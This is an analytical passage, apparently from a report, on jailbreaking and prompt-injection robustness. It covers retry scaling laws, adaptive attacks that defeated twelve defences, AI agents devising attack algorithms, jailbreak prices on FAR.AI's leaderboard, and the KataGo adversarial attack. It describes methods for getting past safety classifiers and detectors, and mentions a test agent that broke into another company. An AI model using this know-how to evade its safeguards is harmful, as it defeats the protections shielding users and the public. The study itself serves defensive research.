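If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. If a defence cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker can still reach about 63% by making 1,000 attempts.

Real attempts succeed less often than that. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested about the simplest form of retrying. A program made random changes to a forbidden request, such as odd capitals or scrambled letters, and sent version after version until one worked. The researchers tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests (about one of them) when asked once in plain words, to 41% within 100 altered versions, and to 78% within 10,000.

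If every request had the same chance per attempt, the 41% would imply a chance of about 0.5%, and 10,000 attempts would have broken all 159 requests. Instead, more than a fifth held out. Hughes and colleagues found that success rose roughly according to a power law, where $N$ is the number of attempts, ASR is the share of requests broken, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

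The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that $b$ is about 0.28. Making ten times as many attempts then raises the attacker's success rate from 41% to about 62%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 78%, and a third would raise it to about 88% if the law still held.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the slow climb. Using the same data, it shows that the simple formula does describe each individual request, but that $p$ differs enormously between requests. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of being broken per attempt and half have a 0.01% chance. After 100 attempts, almost all of the easy half would be broken but only 1% of the hard half, for a total of about 50%. Ten thousand attempts would bring the total to about 82%. If every request had the average chance of about 5% instead, 100 attempts would break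 more than 99% of them.

This is why one cannot treat attempts as independent draws with the average chance of success. A hundred failures are strong evidence that a request is hard, so the next attempt will probably fail too. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears exactly when the density of requests with success chance $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had no such tail of hard requests. Every request succeeded within the limit on attempts, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

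The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked five small open models and found that the exponent changes as the number of attempts grows. In Biroli's model, where success depends on both the request and the particular random change, the exponent slowly rises, so a power law fitted to the first few hundred attempts would understate what a very patient attacker can achieve. Earlier forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were similarly too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

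Successful prompts were also unreliable, producing harmful answers only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. With 500 attempts, altered prompts drew harmful answers to 68% of requests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 times as many as repeating the plain request did. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues more generally that a success rate for $N$ attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different.

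Retries also multiply grading errors. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in one case, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model judged the answers. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every reply their grader flagged.

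How much retrying helps therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred forbidden answers will get one quickly, but one who needs a particular answer may still not have it after many tries.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

An attacker who uses each refusal to choose the next attempt does better than one who retries at random. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much better, using 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or on automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

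Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internals to calculate which changes to a prompt will help the attack. In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model proposes prompts and is trained further with rewards for the ones that work. In search attacks, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. Human attacks came from more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. All four follow the same cycle of proposing an attempt, scoring it, keeping the best and adjusting. None of the methods was new, and for each defence the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

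| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Mark or repeat the trusted part of the prompt, or add wording optimised to prevent harmful replies | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: 95% or more; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Teach the model to resist examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
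| Detectors | A separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden checks | Give the model a secret test task to see whether outside text has taken it over | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The defences were evaluated on different tests and models, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that the original figures were a poor guide to how well the defences resist adaptive attacks. MetaSecAlign had reported that the standard attacks in one test succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. The search often got past MELON by luck, and it succeeded more often once it had details of the defence, because it could then write instructions that applied only when MELON's hidden check was not running.

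People did even better than the automated search. Together, the participants broke all 29 scenarios that both faced, while the search broke 69% with up to 800 queries on each. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search was run only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

The choice of protected model also made a large difference. Without any added defence, the search succeeded in every test on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 75% of tests on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting lowered the GPT-5 Mini figure to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believed that a bigger search budget would break this model too, but they did not show it. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

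Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. This is the convention in security research, where a good design should hold against an attacker who knows it thoroughly and has plenty of computing power. They argued that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. But a day on a cluster is a serious obstacle for many real attackers, and the study cannot show which of them a defence would deter.

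Some of the study's data indicate how much work an attack takes, and the results are mixed. In the tests where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 13 without a defence and 20 with MELON, an increase too small to deter many attackers. But in one challenge of the human competition, MELON reduced the share of submissions that fooled a version of the same model from 11.1% to 0.4%, which raised the number of submissions per success from 9 to about 250. This 28-fold increase is not a general estimate, because MELON made little or no difference with some other models and participants did not put equal effort into every challenge. It does show that a defence can fail by the study's standard and still make an attacker work much harder.

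Nasr and colleagues also left out designs in which the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks could not have worked against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios, because the text could no longer change the plan. These designs suit only some tasks. But all 12 broken defences relied on a model to recognise or resist an attack, so their failure is no reason to think that defences without this reliance would fail in the same way.

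### Attack algorithms devised by AI

Tailoring an attack to a defence used to require scarce expertise. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment where AI coding agents did much of this work. The researchers gave the agents a library of more than 30 earlier attack methods, their results and a fixed computing budget, and told them to keep devising better methods. The agents wrote algorithms that search for harmful prompts, rather than writing the prompts themselves, then tested the algorithms and built on the results largely without human help.

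One target was a safety classifier that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects past it, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Another target was the largest version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents' best algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests against it, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on the task of forcing smaller, unrelated models to produce random strings of text. The gains therefore came from a better way of searching that also worked on other models.

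The agents had few fundamentally new ideas. They made most of their progress by combining and tuning existing methods, and agents without the library did far worse. But the tuned combinations beat everything researchers had published, which suggests that earlier tests had underestimated even the known attacks.

The algorithms need white-box access. Anyone has that access to a model whose parameters are public, but when a company keeps a model on its own servers, only the company has it, unless someone steals the parameters. The company can use such agents to attack its own defences before release, which *Claudini* argues should be the minimum test for any claim of robustness. Automation could therefore help defenders of closed models more than their attackers, at least for this type of attack. Both sides can use automated black-box attacks, such as the search used by Nasr and colleagues.

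### What the defender can do in return

The attacker's four advantages are greatest against a defender who releases a model and then does nothing. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt and reply, decides how much an attacker learns from a failed attack, can close accounts, and can change its safeguards for all users at once.

Consider what bans do to the arithmetic of retries. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account banned. With unlimited attempts and no bans, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. With one account, the chance of succeeding before the ban is only

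$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.05} = \frac{1}{6}$$

no matter how patient the attacker is. With ten accounts, however, the chance is back up to 84%. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. In the 2026 interview, Gleave called present bans weak, because resellers make them easy to get around, and suggested that companies require a minimum deposit. In this example, an attacker would lose five deposits, on average, before succeeding.

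Companies can limit how long an attack remains useful by repairing their systems centrally. Gleave compared jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but retraining a separate safety classifier is cheap, so a company can close a gap soon after noticing it. An attacker who uses a jailbreak quietly may keep it for a while, but one who uses it on a large scale will probably lose it. This weakens the attacker's advantage of needing only one success.

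Defenders can slow an attacker's search by limiting feedback. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. A detector that reveals its confidence score similarly shows an attacker partial progress. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues ran against detectors used these scores, and they noted that with only a signal of success or failure, the search would be close to random. Hiding the scores is only a partial defence, because the human participants broke every challenge with limited information, and attackers can practise on a similar model that they control.

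The harmful task itself can also favour the defender. Fooling an image classifier takes only one wrong label, but getting help with a complicated weapon requires a model to understand the aim and keep helping through a long exchange, and the defender needs to notice only once. If each of 50 steps has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker completes all of them unnoticed only 8% of the time. As with retries, however, the chances are probably not independent, because a monitor that misses a disguise once will probably miss it again.

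Partly for this reason, Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that "it's defense dominant with the right technologies", at least for stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. Gleave had changed position after a decade of work on adversarial robustness, much of it spent arguing that attackers would keep the upper hand. The new claim is an expert's judgement about where the technology is heading, and it assumes safeguards that no company has yet fully combined. Gleave says a determined, well-resourced expert could still break the best-protected models with weeks of work.

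Gleave also made two exceptions. The first is dual-use requests, which are common and where the same answer can serve attack or defence. When an OpenAI test agent broke into another company, Hugging Face, investigators had to use an openly released model because the closed ones refused to help. A company that refuses all such requests harms legitimate users, but allowing them will let some attackers through. The second exception is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once a model runs on the attacker's computer, its developer cannot watch the traffic, ban the user or repair the copy. FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one.

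### Could defence win, as it did in cryptography?

Defenders who stop monitoring and repairing their systems will fall behind. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility of a more lasting change and cites cryptography as a precedent, because defenders there pulled ahead after decades in which the two sides were evenly matched. For most of history people broke each other's ciphers, and both the Allies and Germany did so regularly in the Second World War. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its key was too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), dates from 2001 and remains unbroken.

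Key length explains much of cryptography's success. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all, while the user hardly notices the difference. DES had a 56-bit key, and the shortest AES key has 128 bits, which gives $2^{72}$ times as many possibilities.

In July 2026 an AI model's attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, tested the analogy. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the relevant mathematics, took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find a symmetry that others had missed. Exploiting it roughly halves the effective key strength. For the smallest version of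 HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day.

The precedent still holds. The attack came before anyone had deployed HAWK, during a public review meant to expose such flaws. The work needed to break HAWK still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so doubling the key would restore the lost security. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and longer keys would have taken most of that away, which is another form of the robustness tax. The same research had almost no effect on the security of AES. The model made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack is still wholly impractical and does not work on the full cipher, which has 10 rounds of scrambling instead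 of 7.

In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), a cryptographer points out that the HAWK attack required only a more thorough use of familiar tools, not fundamentally new mathematics. The agents in the Claudini experiment made progress in the same way. The cryptographer thinks that ciphers like AES are messy enough to resist this approach and that AI may help strengthen them, but is less confident about public-key systems, such as signature schemes, because they depend on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied. Later results are similarly mixed. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported on four papers that Anthropic released at the end of November. One describes new ways for a future quantum computer to attack two current encryption standards, though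 neither is under immediate threat, and the other three support the security of systems of that type.

For machine learning, the more worrying part of the HAWK episode is that two years of expert review guaranteed so little. A model's safeguards often get much less scrutiny before release. When attackers have automated tools that can run continuously, having survived past attacks is weaker evidence that a system will survive the next one.

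A deeper weakness in the analogy with cryptography is that machine learning has nothing like a key. No known setting lets a developer double an attacker's work with almost no effect on users. Robust training and stricter filters do make attacks harder, but they usually reduce accuracy or usefulness. Cryptographers can also state exactly what counts as a break, whereas people disagree about which answers are harmful. AES has stayed the same for 25 years while researchers attacked it, but companies replace their models every few months, so evidence about one model only partly applies to the next.

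The 2023 post describes a fixed balance between attack and defence as the natural expectation, since progress in machine learning tends to improve both. The systems of 2040 would then resist the attacks of 2020 but fall to newer ones. Human-level intelligence would not guarantee robustness either, since people lose their savings or their freedom to cults. The post gives two reasons for hope. The first is that perfect robustness is possible in narrow settings, such as a program that never loses at noughts and crosses. The second is that once much of the economy depends on AI, spending on robustness could rival what the world now spends on all information security.

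### If robustness never arrives

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also considers what might happen if nobody ever solves robustness. It supposes that developers have somehow built a highly capable system with the goals they intended. States or hostile AI systems could still trick it into acting against its users, which would make it a tempting target. Since no technical defence would be good enough, its owners would look for non-technical protection.

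They might rely on deterrence. A state that expects retaliation may limit itself to espionage, which is harder to notice, or to narrow sabotage like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. According to the post, this arrangement is unstable. Nuclear deterrence involves a few known states, and a missile's launch site usually reveals who fired it, but cyberattacks are hard to trace and far more people can carry them out. Deterrence also does little against a terrorist group with nothing to lose.

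Another possibility is an agreement similar to an arms control treaty, since most AI systems and their owners would lose from open conflict. Unlike human states, AI systems might be able to alter themselves so that they provably cannot attack other members. Verifying that they have done so would be difficult. If the inspectors are exploitable models, a cheating system could try to fool them.

Or one system might gain such a lead that weaker attackers could no longer threaten it. This would protect that system without making it fully robust, and it would concentrate enormous power in whoever controlled it. To avoid a fight for that position, rival developers might pool their efforts in a single system that balanced their interests. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 but states never adopted. It would have given the United Nations a permanent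 monopoly over nuclear technology, with sanctions that even the permanent members of the Security Council could not escape.

According to the post, conflict was likely if neither deterrence nor a dominant system emerged, and conflict usually destroys more than anyone gains. But AI systems might fight largely by stealing resources, which would destroy less than conventional war.

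## What it costs to break a deployed model

In 2023 Gleave proposed calling robustness solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Whether an exploit is practical depends largely on how much effort and money it takes. A jailbreak that takes specialists several weeks is out of reach for most would-be attackers, but almost anyone can use one that takes fifteen minutes. Testers measure this difficulty by the attack success rate, the hours of expert work, or the money an attacker spends to find a universal jailbreak.

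### Success rates

A success rate means little unless we know which attacks the testers tried. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

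The quickest of the three attacks took about 15 minutes. Someone had posted it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The second, which claimed special authority for the user, took 45 minutes to develop. The third took 150 minutes. It supplied the opening of the model's reply, including a fake safety assessment, and so exploited the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues had measured in 2024. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company can still add protection that it can't add to downloaded copies.

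For prompt injection, the success rate is often the most useful of the three measures, because one attack can reach many victims. If a malicious email works on only 1% of AI assistants, an attacker who sends it to 100,000 inboxes still succeeds against 1,000. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, worked with the security company Gray Swan on a public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models by the average success rate of attacks the institute selected from the competition.

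Scores of this kind let testers compare many models cheaply, but they can overstate the security of a model whose developer has already seen similar attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that in June 2026 Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The same caution applies to that result.

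### FAR.AI's leaderboard

To measure the cost in money, testers need a search they can repeat on every model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built one from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Twenty-three are framings that can carry a harmful request by themselves. The rest modify an attack, for example by adding a persona, encoding the text or sending a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

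The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500. The researchers also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for dangerous technical details without stating a purpose, and the other half made the harmful aim plain. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the technical half, then had outside experts review the results.

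Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If at least four succeeded, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if at least half of those succeeded, they ran it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the full set, or 54 requests, in at least one domain. This is a narrower meaning of "universal" than in some other studies, because the attack need not work outside that domain.

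The main results come from two rounds of testing, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-composed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,200 |
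| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,200 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all the attacks.

Skill greatly raised the success rate. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer composed from the same techniques. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to either model. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would probably break Grok 4.5 on the first or second try, and so would pay less than the average cost of a random search.

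In biology, unlike in the other domains, random search found no universal jailbreak for either of the weaker models, and the expert-composed attacks yielded none for Grok 4.5. The paper's biology results contradict FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

The automatic grader may have missed some successes. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would be recorded as working on only 67% of them, below the 75% needed to count. The zeros for the strongest models are more reliable, because human reviewers found no real successes among 200 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus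 4.7, earlier models from the same two companies.

### What the prices include

The $58 is an average. FAR.AI divided what it spent on querying Grok 4.5 in the random search, roughly $3,700, by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. Most attackers need only one jailbreak, and they need to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second price, for an attacker who tests one candidate at a time and stops at the first that passes:

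$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried}$$

An attacker can test each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and discard it if fewer than four succeed. If at least four succeed, the attacker continues to a total of 103 requests, enough for reasonable statistical confidence that the candidate is universal. Suppose that one candidate in 50 is universal, 10% pass the first screen and each attempt costs 20 cents. Each candidate then takes an average of $8 + 0.1 \times 95 = 17.5$ attempts, and finding a universal jailbreak costs about $175. Without the screen, each candidate would take 103 attempts, and the total would be about $1,030.

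FAR.AI's calculation also gives less weight to borderline candidates and raises the price when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, since these expose fewer weaknesses than different attacks would. On this measure, breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards costs $206, or $954 without the screen. The simple average in the same domain is $24. All three figures describe the same model in the same month, so a price means little unless readers know how it was calculated. The ranking is more dependable. The researchers varied their assumptions widely, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other two well above both.

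The $14,200 figure is an estimated minimum, because FAR.AI found no jailbreak whose cost it could measure. If each attack has a chance $p$ of being universal, the chance that 1,000 independent attacks all fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks are universal, and that an attacker would need to try more than 330 on average. FAR.AI multiplied this number of attempts by the cost of testing each one. Grok 4.5 has the same minimum in biology, where FAR.AI also found no jailbreak. The figure mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so it cannot be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

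All these prices cover only the fees for using the model. They leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which an attacker would have to repeat or obtain, and the wages of anyone who guides the search. They also leave out the risk of a ban, even though FAR.AI's random search began by sending each model 40,000 harmful requests.

Prices can also change quickly, since developers often replace their models. Expert-composed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four domains. The security company F5 publishes a separate index. In August, its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, in line with FAR.AI's results. A later F5 ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, placed Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable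 5.1 seventh. F5 uses its own scoring, so its ranks do not translate into prices, but they are a good reason not to apply the July figures to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which all came out later.

### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute has mostly measured how long its own specialists take to break a model. Its December 2025 report compares two unnamed models, released six months apart, on biological misuse, one of the best-defended domains. The first took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known attack, which succeeded on 98% of requests. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack, which succeeded on 89%. The institute had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then.

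The increase did not apply to every model or every kind of request. The institute needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to break the same model's safeguards against other harmful requests. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, reports a similar gap between companies in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours. Where a company had concentrated its effort mattered a great deal. A later section discusses whether the models' capability mattered too.

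Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". The time needed depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The 10-minute break was fast because someone else had already invented the attack. A novice might need far longer than seven hours to devise the second attack, or might never manage it. Each figure also comes from a single search by one team, which luck could have shortened or lengthened.

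Times from different years are hard to compare because attackers improve too. In 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. The second model in the 2025 report had taken about as long, but that test concerned biology, and Davies had said that the institute's methods grew more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. Defences could therefore have improved even though the times were similar.

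Anthropic's June 2026 system card concludes that breaking Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Part of its evidence is a public bug bounty, which paid outsiders to find flaws. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular tasks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. If every hour had the same chance of success, this would suggest with 95% confidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than 330 hours on average. But bounty participants vary widely in skill, and an hour of a beginner's work may have very little chance of success. A cyber jailbreak did lead to temporary restrictions on Fable 5 in June, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* covers the model's later return to service.

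Anthropic also ran an automated attack in which the attacker had up to 400 turns and could back up and try something else when a safeguard blocked it. The attack succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. FAR.AI's leaderboard showed no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, so the two tests measured different things.

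### Holding in one test and breaking in another

GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a model that resisted one set of attacks but not another. In July 2026 its flagship version, Sol, withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. But according to the security site Penligent, in every round of testing before its launch, the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for its cyber safeguards, some within hours.

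Timing explains part of this. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added protection against them before release, so FAR.AI faced an improved system. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, according to its *GPT-5.6* system card. At an illustrative price of a dollar an hour, this would come to $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200.

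The kind of attack matters more, because FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance and did not change it in response to the model's replies. Experts read each refusal and adapt, as did the attackers who defeated the 12 defences tested by Nasr and colleagues in 2025. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search for so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

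One of the methods they left out is Boundary Point Jailbreaking (Davies and colleagues, 2026), which automatically searches for text that gets a request past a safety classifier, using only black-box access. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it against the classifiers Anthropic uses to protect its models, with 25 harmful biology requests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Depending on the model, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier. The test was small and used older models than those on the leaderboard, but it shows how often an adaptive search can get past safeguards that stop most fixed attacks.

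The tests also differed in what a jailbreak had to do. FAR.AI scored answers in a chat, with at most a few scripted follow-ups, while the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 supported long cyber tasks with tools. FAR.AI also counted an attack only if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain, so it excluded attacks that worked on half of them, although such an attack might be enough for someone with one particular aim.

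A low price on the leaderboard is therefore stronger evidence that a model is vulnerable than a high price is that a model is secure. If known techniques can break a model for $58, a better attacker is unlikely to need more. But a skilled attacker may still find a cheaper way into a model that resists those techniques. If a specialist charged $200 an hour, the six hours that the institute spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the leaderboard's minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol. So FAR.AI treats resistance to its attacks as a minimum standard, not as proof of security.

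### What the attacker gets

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only if the model still gives good answers. Earlier research had found that jailbreaking a model can make it less capable, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". A model that must decode a disguised question and play a role may answer less accurately. The leaderboard did not measure this effect, because its graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct.

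In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 disguised text with ciphers. As a safe substitute for harmful requests, they used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

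The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost only 7.7% and still outscored an unattacked Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. Stronger models were better at reading the ciphers, which explains much of the difference. Jailbreaks that added more text generally lowered scores more, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. It adds text aimed at the classifier and leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally.

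Multiple-choice questions are far simpler than developing a weapon or breaking into a network. Jailbroken models lost more performance on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. The jailbreak tax might therefore still be substantial on long projects. The results for GPT-5.6 suggest that skilled attackers can avoid it even on those projects. Penligent reports that the institute's jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks intact. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks to weaken a model when arguing that it is safe to release.

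## Whether more capable systems are harder to exploit

The best-protected models of 2026 are both much more capable and much harder to jailbreak than the models of 2023. If greater capability made them harder to jailbreak, developers could expect ordinary progress to make models more secure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* casts doubt on this, largely on the basis of an experiment with the board game Go.

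### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search follows promising moves into future positions, applies the network to each one, and uses the results to choose a move. Each step of this search is called a visit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner.

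Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attackers had to be able to run that network but did not need to see its parameters. Because the adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

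The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, it produced the cyclic attack.

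In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Human amateurs see the danger easily, and they beat the adversary, which plays ordinary Go badly.

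Training this adversary took about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The 2023 post gave the last figure as 76%, a difference within the roughly 12-point margin of error for 50 games.

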